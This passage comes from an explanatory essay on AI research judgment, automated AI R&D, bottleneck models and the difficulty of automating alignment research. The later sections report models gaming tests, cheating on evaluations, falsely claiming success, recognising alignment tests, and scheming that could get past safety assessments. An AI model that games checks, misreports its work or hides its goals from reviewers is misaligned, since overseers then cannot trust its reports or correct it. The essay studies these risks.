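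The agents never learned to avoid damage, which in this game removes cards from the player's deck and ends the day when the deck runs out. An expert loses about 0.6 cards per round and gets about 15 rounds a day. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 lost 2.1 and got fewer than eight, not much better than the five rounds of random play. They also explored little, as the agents in the shadow evaluations did. The best deck might allow twice the score of the worst, but Opus 4.8 tried only a quarter to a fifth as many decks as the older Opus 4.1. When Epoch AI supplied an experienced player's advice, the models achieved only 2 to 3.5 more objectives, so bad notes weren't the whole problem. (A more detailed guide later helped more.)

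Those results are now out of date. Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* measures learning by subtraction:

learning score = best of two games after eight practice games − best of two games without practice

In July, the models' learning scores were negative or indistinguishable from zero. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 was gaining five objectives from practice in one experimental setting, and other frontier models were gaining two or three. GPT-6 Astra got a perfect score in more than half its attempts by exploiting one powerful card, according to Epoch AI's *Benjamin Ou*. Epoch AI then banned the card, although the best human player in its study had used the same trick.

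Agents can therefore learn from a handful of attempts, at least when each game ends with a score. A researcher gets no such score after a comparable amount of work, and may not know for months whether a project was a mistake. The agents also kept what they learned only in notes and summaries, so a new copy of the model without those notes and summaries would have to learn the same things again.

### Is judgment hard only because projects are long?

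People who say that agents lack judgment may simply be seeing them fail at long tasks. To estimate an agent's time horizon, METR first has to find out how long each task takes a skilled person. For most tasks it pays people to do the work and takes the geometric mean of their successful times. It then fits a curve to each agent's results, which can be written as

probability of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

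where t is the human time for a task and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The value h is the time horizon, because the agent succeeds half the time when t = h. The horizon measures difficulty, so an agent with a horizon of 12 hours may finish a 12-hour task much sooner.

According to Clark, the horizon rose from about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5 in 2022 to 40 minutes for OpenAI's o1 in 2024 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026. METR's November update added much longer tasks because its previous set couldn't give reliable estimates above 16 hours. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. It cites The Information for both figures.

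The trend in time horizons is more certain than any one estimate of a horizon. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation, but accounting for people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47 percent. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that difficulty for AI hardly changes across tasks that take people 2 to 30 minutes. Extending a horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

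Task length can't fully explain weak judgment, because agents' success varies so much among tasks of the same length. In METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR's tasks have clear goals and automatic scoring. Agents did worse on messier tasks, and their performance dropped substantially when METR judged their work as a whole instead of scoring it automatically.

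Some judgment tasks are short, too. Experts took only about ten minutes to judge each TASTE proposal, yet most models did little better than chance. That time doesn't include the experts' years of training, but neither do the ten minutes an experienced programmer might spend fixing a bug, and models are good at such fixes.

Weak judgment still does more harm in longer projects, although shortening them wouldn't improve the agent's judgment. An agent that gets each step right 99 percent of the time and never notices its errors has about a 50 percent chance of completing 69 steps without one (0.99⁶⁹ ≈ 0.50). In programming, failed tests expose many errors before the agent builds on them. In an open-ended project, the agent has to notice for itself that a measure is circular or a baseline is broken.

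### Prompts and scaffolds

Some apparent weaknesses come from how a model is tested. The programmer Simon Willison reports that on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent with the standard scaffold and 99.9 percent with one from OpenAI. OpenAI's scaffold preserved the model's reasoning between requests, and the run cost $19,000 instead of $26,000. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, Astra chose which notes to carry forward and invented a compact notation for objects, rules and plans.

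The best settings also differ by model. When an agent's record of its work grows too long, the scaffold replaces it with a summary. On Earthborne Rangers, GPT-5.5 scored 13.3 percentage points higher when this happened at 250,000 tokens rather than near the model's limit, while Fable 5 scored 11.9 points lower. Anyone who tested both models with one setting would have underestimated one of them. An outside audit concluded that the benchmark was not getting the models to perform as well as they could.

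Encouragement may help agents that give up too early. According to Anthropic, a Claude model that found a new result about the Riemann zeta function doubted the result at first and reached it only after "some encouraging prompts". The agents that dropped promising methods after a few bad runs behaved similarly. Encouraging an agent is riskier when it has no proof to check, because it may persist just as readily with a bad idea.

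Better scaffolds have done less for open-ended research so far. GPT-5.6 Sol still did poorly in its shadow evaluation with its native scaffold and repeated restarts, and Fable 5 remained below the experts' level on TASTE even with extra reasoning. A scaffold can help a model remember its evidence and keep working, but it can't supply evidence about which projects succeed.

### Are the lagging skills improving?

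A high score from a new model shows a trend only if an older model has a score on the same test, but few tests of judgment have results for successive models.

| Skill | Earlier result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Suggesting a better next step than a researcher who went wrong (Anthropic) | Opus 4.5: 51% | Mythos Preview: 64% |
| Picking the sounder of two experiment designs (Ebadian and colleagues) | Opus 4.6: 43% | Opus 5: 77.9% |
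| Choosing experiments, as a compute multiplier (Jaffe and Sherburn) | Opus 5: 1.12 | Opus 5.5: 2.3 |
| Extra game objectives after practice (Epoch AI) | July 2026 models: zero or less | Opus 5.5: 5 |

All four improved, but the evidence is weak. The 13-point rise in Anthropic's test is only about twice its standard error if the two sets of answers are independent. The compute multipliers cover four problems for Opus 5 and eight for Opus 5.5, so part of that increase may come from the choice of problems. The clearest gain is in spotting a planted flaw, a task with a fairly definite right answer. None of the tests compares successive models on choosing whole projects, which companies still leave to people.

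Progress in coding can't fill this gap in the data. A doubling of the time horizon and a 13-point rise in a win rate are in different units, so comparing them doesn't show whether judgment is catching up with coding or falling further behind. METR's test of designing new evaluations has a different problem. If no model produces a useful design, every model scores zero, so the test can't show which models came close.

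It would be more informative to test every major model on both a skill with a clear score and one without. METR (2026) used such a pair in its September evaluation of Opus 5.5, which included a version of the NanoGPT speedrun and a set of rated conceptual arguments. Companies may already have better unpublished data.

### How could a model acquire taste?

One view is that taste will improve with larger models and more training, as many other skills have. Clark thinks that if scaling continues, models may become creative enough to replace researchers as a source of new ideas, and sees a more than 60 percent chance of AI research with no human involvement by the end of 2028. Models could also learn from more material than any one person has time to read, such as a company's internal proposals, experiment logs and discussions, including those from abandoned projects. Long reasoning might then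 make up for weak intuition.

AI has improved at mathematical proof faster than some skeptics expected. In 2022 the computer scientist Lance Fortnow wrote that AI was a long way from filling in the details of the informal proofs in one of his papers. In Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), he admits he failed to imagine that within five years models would find the proofs themselves. He still expects that settling P versus NP, the most famous open problem in his field, will need new techniques that AI won't come up with on its own.

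The opposing view is that a model needs many more real experiments before it can choose good ones. Company logs mostly record projects that people already thought worth trying, so they contain little about rejected ones. Much of what researchers know is unwritten and spread across many people. Reasoning for longer probably has diminishing returns if the model starts with poor intuitions about what works. On this view, agents must first get good at running experiments, then develop taste from the results.

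The two views differ most on whether lessons from small experiments carry over to large ones. An agent can learn from thousands of small training runs which changes tend to help, but if it trains only on small runs, it could learn to reject methods like SDPO, which help only in larger models. If taste comes mainly from general ability, new models should get better at choosing projects even in fields where they have seen few results. If taste comes mainly from experiments, they should improve first on choices that a short training run can settle, and last on those that need a very large one.

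## How much would a lagging skill slow automated research?

At companies such as Anthropic, agents write most of the code while people still choose the projects. If choosing takes as long as ever, faster coding can only speed up the whole process so far. Engineers who speed up computer programs face the same limit, and they calculate it with Amdahl's law. For a job made up of several tasks,

overall speedup = 1 / Σ(share of time ÷ speedup of that task)

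where the shares are fractions of the original time and add up to 1.

Take a research project that used to last 100 days. The figures here are illustrative, not measurements.

| Phase | Days before | Speedup | Days after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decide | 10 | 1 | 10 |
| Design | 15 | 2 | 7.5 |
| Build | 35 | 20 | 1.75 |
| Run | 20 | 10 | 2 |
| Analyze | 15 | 2 | 7.5 |
| Communicate | 5 | 10 | 0.5 |
| Whole project | 100 | 3.4 | 29.25 |

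Building is 20 times as fast, but the project is only about 3.4 times as fast. Deciding grows from 10 percent of the project's time to 34 percent. If agents could build, run and communicate instantly, the project would still take 25 days, a speedup of 4.0. Doubling the speed of deciding, with everything else as in the table, would cut the project to 24.25 days, a speedup of 4.1.

Amdahl's law assumes that every project needs the same tasks, one after another, and that faster work is as good as slower work. Companies can avoid some of the waiting by overlapping projects, with agents building one while people choose the next. But a team that needs ten days for each choice still can't start more than one project every ten days. The assumption about quality is more doubtful. An agent could choose a bad project in seconds, and under the law this would still be an enormous speedup.

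### Replacing good choices with more experiments

Suppose one in five of the projects a person picks succeeds, but only one in twenty of those an agent picks. On average, the agent then needs twenty projects to get one success, four times the person's five.

In the example above, everything except deciding now takes 19.25 days. If a person chooses the projects, the five needed for a success take 5 × 29.25 ≈ 146 days when done in a row, while the twenty needed if an agent chooses instantly take 20 × 19.25 = 385 days. Handing the choice to the agent would make the next success take 2.6 times as long, even though it would remove the longest phase of each project.

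The result reverses once projects are short enough. If everything except deciding takes c days, the agent's choices lead to a success sooner when

20c < 5(c + 10), or c < 3.3 days.

A company could also run the twenty projects at the same time, and then the main drawback is the expense. If a test costs $50, the person spends $250 per success and the agent $1,000, a difference that hardly matters. If a test costs $10 million, they spend $50 million and $200 million. Working around the agent's weaker judgment is therefore cheap in small experiments but very expensive in the largest training runs.

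Some researchers already accept a low success rate and run more tests. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) describes an agent that the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy set to work on a small language model. In two days it tried about 700 changes, training for about five minutes on each, and found about 20 that helped, or one in 35. Together, those 20 cut the time needed to reach the performance of GPT-2, a 2019 model, by about 11 percent. Someone whose picks worked one time in five would have needed about 100 tests instead of 700, but the 600 extra tests took only about 50 hours on one processor.

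More tests also produce more false successes. Suppose one in twenty useless ideas looks good by chance. The person tests four useless ideas for each real success and the agent tests 19, so they can expect 0.2 and 0.95 false successes, respectively. About one in six of the person's apparent successes would be false, compared with nearly half of the agent's. An agent that makes up for poor choices with more experiments therefore has to be better than a person at checking results, which is another skill that agents haven't fully mastered.

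The value of good judgment also depends on the problem. Cunningham (2025), in *Landscape Shrouded in Clouds*, imagines possible inventions as points in a landscape, with better ones higher up. In a completely random landscape, one result reveals nothing about the next, so nobody can do better than testing. If the landscape has hidden structure, an AI system that understands it can skip many tests. A person can have good taste only in a structured landscape, where an AI system could in principle learn it too.

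People can also keep making the choices and use agents to test them more thoroughly. *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* describes a hypothetical company with 1,000 technical staff, of whom 800 look for improvements to current methods and 200 investigate new ones. Agents could try many variations on a researcher's idea, even if they rarely had such ideas themselves. The essay starts from an estimate that a company's methods become about four times as efficient each year. With ten times as many researchers, the yearly gain might rise to 40 times if plenty of easy improvements remain, but only to eight or even 4.8 times if people have already found most of them. The company would still have to divide its processors among competing projects, which involves internal politics and seems much harder to automate than coding.

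### Can more compute make up for poor judgment?

Economists often describe how well one input can replace another with a constant-elasticity production function. For research with two inputs, it could be

output = [a·C^ρ + (1 − a)·J^ρ]^(1/ρ)

where C is the compute for experiments, J is the quality of judgment, and a is the weight on compute. Each input equals 1 today. The elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1 − ρ), measures how easily one input replaces the other. Suppose the two have equal weight (a = 0.5) and judgment stays at 1 while compute grows.

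| Elasticity σ | Output with 10 times the compute | Output with 100 times the compute | Limit with unlimited compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 1.98 | 2 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | None |
| 2 | 4.3 | 30 | None |

If σ is below 1, poor judgment eventually stops progress from speeding up, however many processors a company buys. If σ is 1 or more, more compute can always make up for poor judgment, though at σ = 1 each doubling of output takes four times the compute. Amdahl's law has the same mathematical form as the case σ = 0.5, so it is only one of many possible assumptions about substitution. The formula is symmetrical, so when σ is below 1, a shortage of processors would also limit an AI system with superb judgment.

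σ is hard to measure, partly because companies have added processors and improved their researchers' tools at the same time. It probably also differs between kinds of research. Trying thousands of settings for a small model is a fair substitute for knowing the right one. But if a method such as SDPO works only in larger models, thousands of tests on small models could all give the same wrong answer.

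*Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (Jones, 2025) identifies three things that determine how much AI speeds up a field: the share of research tasks AI performs, how productive it is at them, and how strong the bottlenecks are. Coding benchmarks mostly provide evidence about productivity, so a large improvement on them could still mean a small improvement in research.

Jones later helped lead Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026), which analyzes about 207,000 research sessions and models several scenarios for faster research. According to a Korean summary, *Anthropic, 과학 연구 세션 20만건 분석 보고서* (2026), AI's current abilities would roughly double research output in statistics and computer science. If AI took over every stage except physical work, output would rise at most 15 to 16 times. Under Amdahl's law, a limit of 16 means that about 6 percent of the work stays at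 its old speed. These scenarios depend on the model's assumptions and are not forecasts. The study also found that researchers used Claude mainly for data analysis and writing, and much less for generating ideas and collecting data, which they considered the most important parts of research.

### Do bottlenecks move in practice?

If AI speeds up only some stages of research, unfinished work should pile up at the others. In *AI in Science* (2026), Codreanu, Imas and colleagues looked for this in a survey of 637 scientists in the US and the UK. On average, the scientists said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week. For somebody who works 40 hours, that means doing the same work in about 33, a speedup of about 1.2 times.

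About 41 percent of the scientists surveyed said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about a quarter said it had shrunk. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* reports that about 44 percent said their main bottleneck had moved over the past two years toward later stages, such as physical experiments and data collection. Of the scientists who saved time with AI, 89 percent spent more than a tenth of that time checking its output, and 46 percent spent more than a quarter.

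A growing backlog makes judgment more valuable. Suppose a laboratory has ten ideas a month and can test eight. If AI raises the number of ideas to 30 and the number of tests to ten, the laboratory can test only a third of its ideas instead of most of them. Automating idea generation therefore makes poor choices about which ideas to test more harmful.

The survey is limited evidence about machine learning. It recruited scientists through online panels, which may have overrepresented frequent AI users, and it relied on their reports of what had changed instead of measurements. Many of the respondents also depend on physical experiments. A biologist may have to test a predicted protein in a living system, while a machine learning researcher needs only processors and time, so the bottleneck in machine learning might move to compute instead of laboratory work. In an interview in *The Next Bottleneck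 in AI for Science* (Gamble, 2026), Codreanu said that the tasks AI may not yet do well still hold back discovery.

A randomized trial gives stronger evidence that faster work doesn't immediately lead to more finished research. In March 2026, researchers at Anthropic recruited social scientists who hadn't adopted coding agents and gave 400 of them two months of access to the company's agent, Claude Code. Anthropic's *Can coding agents accelerate social science?* (2026) reports that after six months the group with access had started 14 percent more empirical projects than the control group, but hadn't submitted or posted more papers. They were also more likely than the control group to use AI for cleaning data (34 percent compared with 25 percent), analysis (42 and 35) and checking whether results hold under other assumptions (39 and 28).

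Choosing, interpreting and writing may have held these researchers back, but six months is also a short time to finish a paper, and some of the extra projects could still become papers. The trial also found that researchers who had adopted agents on their own produced more research than those who hadn't. That comparison can't show how much the agents contributed, because people who adopt new tools early may have been more productive anyway.

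In *Science at the Frontier*, Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026) analyzed more than half a million messages that 1,819 academic scientists sent to ChatGPT. The help was concentrated in reading and writing, which made up more than half of the average scientist's scientific messages. When developing a specific research question, the scientists usually supplied the idea and asked ChatGPT to refine or evaluate it. Of those who answered a survey, 98 percent expected AI to speed up discovery in their field, most often because it completes research tasks faster. Amdahl's law is a reason to be cautious about inferring faster discovery from faster tasks.

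### The apple-picking model

So far the examples have treated each skill as something AI does at a certain speed. Cunningham and Shetty consider another possibility, in which agents find some improvements quickly and others not at all. They compare research to picking apples with a robot that is cheaper than a person but can reach only the lower branches. Agents can find a share λ of all the improvements, while people can find any of them. After spending x_H on people and x_A on agents,

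share not yet found = λ·e^(−r_H·x_H − r_A·x_A) + (1 − λ)·e^(−r_H·x_H)

where r_H and r_A are the rates at which people and agents find improvements per unit of money. The first term covers the low apples, which both can pick, and the second covers the high ones.

Suppose agents can reach 60 percent of the improvements and find them ten times as fast as people for the same money (λ = 0.6, r_A = 1, r_H = 0.1). The table gives the share of improvements that nobody has found yet.

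| Budget | Agents only | People only | Best mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 48% | 82% | 48% |
| 10 | 40% | 37% | 21% |
| 20 | 40% | 14% | 8% |

Agents are far ahead at first, but they never get below 40 percent, and people overtake them at a budget of about 9. This pattern underlies METR's expenditure horizon, the budget at which people and agents make equal progress. It also explains why an agent that beats a person at $1,000 may not be twice as useful at $2,000, since the second run mostly searches where the first has already found the gains.

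The best strategy is to spend on agents until another dollar would find just as much if it went to people. That happens at

x_A = (1/r_A) · ln[λ(r_A − r_H) / ((1 − λ)r_H)] = ln 13.5 ≈ 2.6

and the rest of the budget should go to people. In this example, 2.6 units spent on agents achieve as much as about 8 units spent on people. After that, people reduce what remains at the same percentage rate as before. A new agent therefore causes a one-time jump in progress, unlike in models where AI permanently multiplies researchers' speed.

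A series of better agents could still produce steady acceleration, because each can find improvements that earlier ones couldn't. Cunningham and Shetty expect progress to look fairly smooth in practice, since companies release models often, people's discoveries give agents new things to improve, and AI also helps people work faster. The acceleration also depends on how hard the remaining improvements are to reach. Most of those in pretraining may be hard to reach, because researchers need long, expensive runs to find out whether a change works at scale. Improvements to prompts and scaffolds are easier to test, so agents may be able to find more of them.

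The model also gives a condition for recursive self-improvement without people. The improvements that one generation of agents finds must raise the next generation's reach by more than the last increase. In symbols,

f(λ) · β > 1

where f(λ) is the density of improvements around the agents' current reach and β is how much extra reach each one provides. If there are many improvements just above what agents can do now, each generation makes a larger jump. If the branches thin out, the process slows until people find something new. Cunningham and Shetty call this part of the model a proof of concept, and nobody knows the shape of the real tree.

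Later results support parts of the model. METR's speedruns showed the predicted pattern, but in Prime Intellect's longer runs, Fable 5 made about half of its progress after the first day, so a quick test would have underestimated its reach. Cunningham and Shetty also quote the mathematician Terence Tao, who described AI as good at finding the easiest unsolved problems. Models have since solved some of the hardest, so an agent's reach can rise very quickly in a field with reliable checks.

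### Research taste in forecasts

The assumptions about judgment have a large effect on forecasts. In April 2025 a group of forecasters published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI automates AI research and progress then becomes extremely fast. Its successor, the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), treats coding and research taste as separate skills. Taste here includes setting research directions, selecting experiments and learning from the results. In the model,

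research effort = research taste × experiment throughput

Throughput depends on both coding and compute, so faster coding helps less and less when compute is scarce. Better taste makes each experiment more valuable, so doubling taste doubles research effort even with the same compute.

The model has three stages. AI first automates all of a company's coding, then matches the taste of the company's best researcher, and finally improves itself without people. A lag in taste lengthens the second stage. The length of that stage depends on how good AI's taste is when coding is fully automated, how quickly taste improves after that, and how much automated coding can speed up research while people still make the choices.

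In the third stage, the forecasters ask what would happen if taste kept improving with no further gains in coding or compute. Better taste speeds up research, which produces AI with still better taste, but new ideas also become harder to find. In the median case, the growing difficulty of finding ideas outweighs the gains from taste, and each doubling of research speed takes 20 percent longer than the last. In 38 percent of simulations, each doubling is faster than the last. *AI 2027* had assumed that each doubling would take about 70 percent as long as the one before. If the first doubling took a year, ten doublings would take 3.2 years under that assumption and 26 years in the new median case. The complete model also includes growing compute and better coding, so it predicts faster progress than this taste-only case.

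Most of this difference comes from a lower estimate of how quickly AI's taste improves. The forecasters had little direct evidence about taste, so they looked at how quickly AI had passed through the range of human ability on other measures. Some of them raised the estimate slightly in 2026 after early results from a test of taste.

Bottlenecks also affected the forecast for coding. The median date for a superhuman coder moved from 2027 in the older model to the end of 2031 in the newer one. The forecasters attribute about two years of the delay to a smaller estimated effect of partial automation and about one year to including experiment compute as an input.

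METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) combines taste and engineering, so its author uses it to predict when automation will arrive, not how fast AI will improve afterward. The author also criticizes the AI Futures Model for relying too heavily on a guess about time horizons. Changing that guess could move the date for fully automated coding from 2028 to 2049. The simpler model avoids some of these guesses, but it can't show what would happen if coding improved much faster than taste.

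### The Amdahl objection

*AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* argues that the scenario's very large speedups leave too little room for bottlenecks. *Couldn't the Amdahl's Law argument work in the opposite direction*, a discussion of the essay, illustrates the objection with numbers. Suppose AI research consists of 200 activities, and AI is far better than people at 150 of them, moderately better at 40 and about as good or worse at the last ten. If those ten make up at least 1 percent of the work and don't speed up, research can become at most 100 times as fast.

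One reply is that AI could do an activity faster than people even if it did it no better. If AI did the last ten activities 30 times as fast as people, the limit would rise from 100 to 3,000. A company could also assign more copies of the AI to the slow activities. In a comment on *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*, a co-author of the AI 2027 scenario maintained that its analysis already accounts for such bottlenecks, but stressed how uncertain the analysis is.

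Much of the disagreement was about a definition. In the scenario, a "superhuman AI researcher" can do every part of AI research, including the parts that need taste, so no skill lags by the time it arrives. In *Updates from Comments on AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*, the critic admitted misunderstanding the term but still found the highest speedups hard to accept. The objection remains strong before that milestone, when some skills do lag.

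The reply has limits too. An AI that thinks 30 times as fast can interpret a finished training run sooner, but the run itself takes just as long. Extra copies help only if the work can be divided among them. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* points out that the usual models of technological progress assume society can use any amount of research effort at once. If some experiments depend on the results of earlier ones, even a million researchers may have to wait for those results.

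### What would make the lag temporary or lasting?

In the 100-day project, if deciding stays at its old speed, the overall speedup can't exceed 10, even if everything else becomes instantaneous. If deciding, designing and analyzing all became ten times as fast without getting worse, the project would take 8.25 days, a speedup of 12. So if judgment improves a few years after coding, the lag only delays most of the acceleration. It limits the acceleration permanently only if judgment never catches up and more experiments can't replace it.

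The lag is likely to be temporary if small experiments reliably predict what happens in large models, because agents could then make up for weak taste by running them. It would also be temporary if models acquired judgment along with other abilities. A clear sign of this would be METR's expenditure horizon becoming undefined, which happens once agents make more progress than people at every budget and the two progress curves no longer cross. If that happened across all the main parts of AI research, METR thinks it would meet many companies' definitions of automated research.

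The lag could last much longer where only the largest training runs give a reliable answer. These runs are rare and expensive, so a company can't let an agent make twenty bad choices to get one good one. The lag would also last longer if agents run out of improvements they can find before they become good enough to find the next ones.

Companies might also keep people in charge of major decisions even after AI can make them well, for example because they don't trust it to pursue the right goals. Human review and approval would then cause the delay. In the illustrative project, an agent that could choose perfectly in a minute would save no time if a committee still took ten days to approve its choice.

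## Why might alignment research be automated later than capabilities research?

Before a company can safely stop approving its agents' decisions, it needs good evidence that the agents pursue the goals it intends, which alignment research is supposed to supply. If agents speed up capabilities research first, models could become far more powerful before anyone knows how to check them. Whether this happens depends heavily on how easily people can evaluate work in each field, because developers need evaluations to train agents and to decide which of their results to use.

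### Three ways to judge research

In his April 2025 essay *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith sorts research into three kinds by how people evaluate it. In "number go up" research, they look at whether a clear measure improved. In "normal science", they ask whether an experiment was well designed, whether a hypothesis fits the data, or whether the mathematics is correct. In conceptual research, neither experiments nor formal methods help much by the time people need to judge the work, so they can evaluate it only by thinking and arguing about it. Alignment and capabilities research both include all three kinds.

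| How people judge the work | Capabilities research | Alignment research |
|---|---|---|
| A number | Lowering a language model's loss on unseen text | Lowering the rate at which a model flatters users or games its tests |
| Experiments or proofs | Finding out why an optimizer helps small models but not large ones | Finding out whether penalizing bad intentions in a model's written reasoning removes them or only hides them |
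| Thinking and arguing | Planning a route to much more general AI before anyone can test the plan | Arguing that a system more capable than its developers would be safe |

Carlsmith categorizes research by how it is evaluated, not by the thinking behind it. Einstein's theory of relativity was a conceptual breakthrough, but it doesn't count as conceptual research in Carlsmith's sense because physicists could check its mathematics and test its predictions.

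One reader of the essay objected that experiments settle less than it suggests. For example, two methods might give reabsorption times of 1 and 10 milliseconds for the same neurotransmitter, and both results might hold up when repeated. More repetitions won't resolve the conflict, because somebody has to realize that the first method measures how fast the molecule leaves the gap between two cells, not how fast it is reabsorbed. Carlsmith replied that once an AI system suggests this explanation, people can test it. That seems right, but it only covers flaws that somebody has pointed out. If a model reports that a paper has no such flaw, people have no equally simple way to test that report, and a safety claim is often a claim that something is absent.

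People have a good record of judging normal science but a much weaker one in philosophy and forecasting, where disagreements can last for centuries. Carlsmith therefore worries most about conceptual alignment research, which includes defining what an agent is, working out how an AI system might become dangerous, and combining evidence into a case for safety. Conceptual work probably makes up a larger share of alignment research than of capabilities research, though nobody has measured either share.

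### Why alignment scores are harder to trust

Alignment work may be harder to automate even when its results can be scored. In capabilities research, a benchmark usually measures something close to what the researcher wants. Lermen (2026), in *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks*, gives the example of SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether models can fix problems in real software. The best models solved about 20 percent of it in 2024 and more than 85 percent by early 2026. Properties such as not deceiving people or not seeking power are much harder to define and score.

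A model may also recognize an alignment test and behave better than it would in ordinary use. When Anthropic audited Claude Mythos Preview, the model mentioned being tested in about 1 percent of transcripts, but probes of its internal activity detected signs of such awareness in 29 percent. Suppressing that signal modestly increased its misbehavior. Capabilities tests can also mislead. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on METR's tasks and could have appeared far more capable than it was, contrary to Lermen's claim that a model can't fake a high score on such tests. But people can usually expose fake ability by giving the model another task, whereas another alignment test may not expose a model that behaves well whenever it suspects it is being tested.

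The two fields also differ in how much failure they can tolerate. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) describes mainstream AI research as built around average performance, whereas alignment research has to deal with the worst cases. An optimizer that speeds up nine training runs in ten is valuable, but a model that behaves well in nine conversations out of ten is not. If a model does something seriously harmful in a share p of conversations, then

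chance of seeing no harm in n tests = (1 − p)ⁿ

To show with 95 percent confidence that a model fails in fewer than one in a million conversations, researchers need about three million tests without a failure. Agents could run those tests, but the result would hold only for conversations like the tested ones. Someone would still have to judge whether real use will include situations the tests left out.

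### Misleading results without sabotage

A leading plan for aligning very capable AI is to have each generation of agents do much of the research needed to align the next. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute argue in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (2026) that this could go catastrophically wrong even if no agent tries to sabotage the work.

Bowkis and colleagues describe a version of the plan in which people and agents have to estimate the probability that the next agent is scheming, which means covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective. They call this estimate the overall safety assessment. If the assessment looks good enough, the company deploys the next agent, which then helps to assess its own successor.

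Alignment researchers can't directly measure whether a suspect system would do serious harm, because they can't put it in a position to do so and watch what happens. They use indirect evidence instead, such as honesty tests, signals from inside the model, and experiments on weaker models. Someone then has to judge what the results imply about the real system. This is a fuzzy task, and Bowkis and colleagues expect human judgment of it to be systematically flawed. Whole fields have made such mistakes before, as when 19th-century physicists widely believed in the luminiferous ether, a medium supposed to carry light, without good evidence.

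If people train agents on flawed judgments, the agents will learn the flaws. Reviewers with the same blind spots will then approve the results. This can happen even if the agents have no hidden motive.

Human researchers make undetected errors too, so the argument depends on whether AI errors would be harder to find. They may be, partly because training rewards work that reviewers approve of. Suppose 100 papers each contain one error, and 80 of the errors are obvious and 20 subtle. Reviewers catch 90 percent of the obvious errors and 10 percent of the subtle ones, so they find 74 of the 100. Now suppose training removes each kind of error in proportion to how often reviewers catch it. The next 100 papers would contain 8 obvious errors and 18 subtle ones, and reviewers would find only about 9 of those 26.

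Training has improved the research in this example, but it has reduced the errors that reviewers find by 88 percent and the errors they miss by only 35 percent. Reviewers who judged the agents by the errors they found would be far too confident in the agents' work. The example also leaves out a worse possibility, that training teaches agents new errors that happen to look convincing.

Agents may also make mistakes that a person wouldn't think to look for. Bowkis and colleagues imagine an agent that writes a test for scheming and saves it as "scheming_test.py", which lets the model being tested see what the test is for. A reviewer who knew about this example would catch it. But models can also pick up clues to a text's authorship that people don't notice, and a reviewer might never check for such a leak.

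Another reason is that a method for aligning systems far beyond human ability might rest on arguments people can't follow, which could leave reviewers unable to find mistakes. This is the most speculative part of the case, since it concerns systems that don't exist yet.

Finally, agents that share parameters, training and data are likely to make the same mistakes, so several copies of a model don't provide independent opinions. In the *DiscoveryAgent* experiment, for instance, three auditors running on GPT-5.6 Sol all overlooked the same missing warning. Human reviewers also share biases, but they come from different backgrounds. Bowkis and colleagues add that agents can produce so much research that people have to review it in a hurry.

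Current models produce misleading work on hard tasks. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' reports that on impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45 percent of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed success in 29 percent of samples. These models are from spring 2026, and the newer GPT-6 Astra described its own work accurately in Welleck's test. But all of these errors were detectable, so both the bad results and the improvement are weak evidence about errors that nobody can detect.

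### Ten sound papers and a wrong conclusion

A safety assessment could be badly wrong even if every paper behind it were sound. Bowkis and colleagues imagine, for example, ten papers that each provide evidence against scheming but all depend on the same theory of how agents work.

Suppose a company starts with a 50 percent probability that its next agent is scheming, and each of ten papers reports a result that is twice as likely if the agent isn't scheming. If the papers are independent, together they multiply the odds against scheming by 2¹⁰ = 1,024, and the probability of scheming falls to about 0.1 percent.

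Now suppose there is still a 20 percent chance, after all ten papers, that the shared theory is wrong. If it is, the results reveal nothing and the probability stays at 50 percent. The overall probability is then

0.8 × 0.1% + 0.2 × 50% ≈ 10%

or about a hundred times as high. Another thousand papers based on the same theory would hardly change it. A single paper that tested the theory could do much more, but somebody would first have to notice that the ten papers all depended on it.

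Some shared assumptions are easy to spot, such as when two papers use the same technique. Others are hidden or appear only in groups of papers. A company could avoid part of the problem by asking an agent to pick the few most important papers, but then the assessment would depend on that agent's judgment.

Bowkis and colleagues see two main ways to train agents for such work, and both have gaps. Developers could train agents on similar tasks that people can check, and hope the skill carries over. But to test whether it does, they would have to evaluate the hard task, which they couldn't do in the first place. Developers could also use AI systems to help people judge the work, for example by splitting a difficult question into easier ones. Some of the easier questions would still need judgment, and existing methods don't handle combining uncertain answers that depend on one another.

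This argument is about whether people should trust automated alignment research. Agents might write alignment papers as quickly as they write capabilities papers, but there will be a delay if a company insists on knowing that the alignment papers are right before it relies on them. Otherwise, there may be no visible delay.

### Claims that are unsafe to verify

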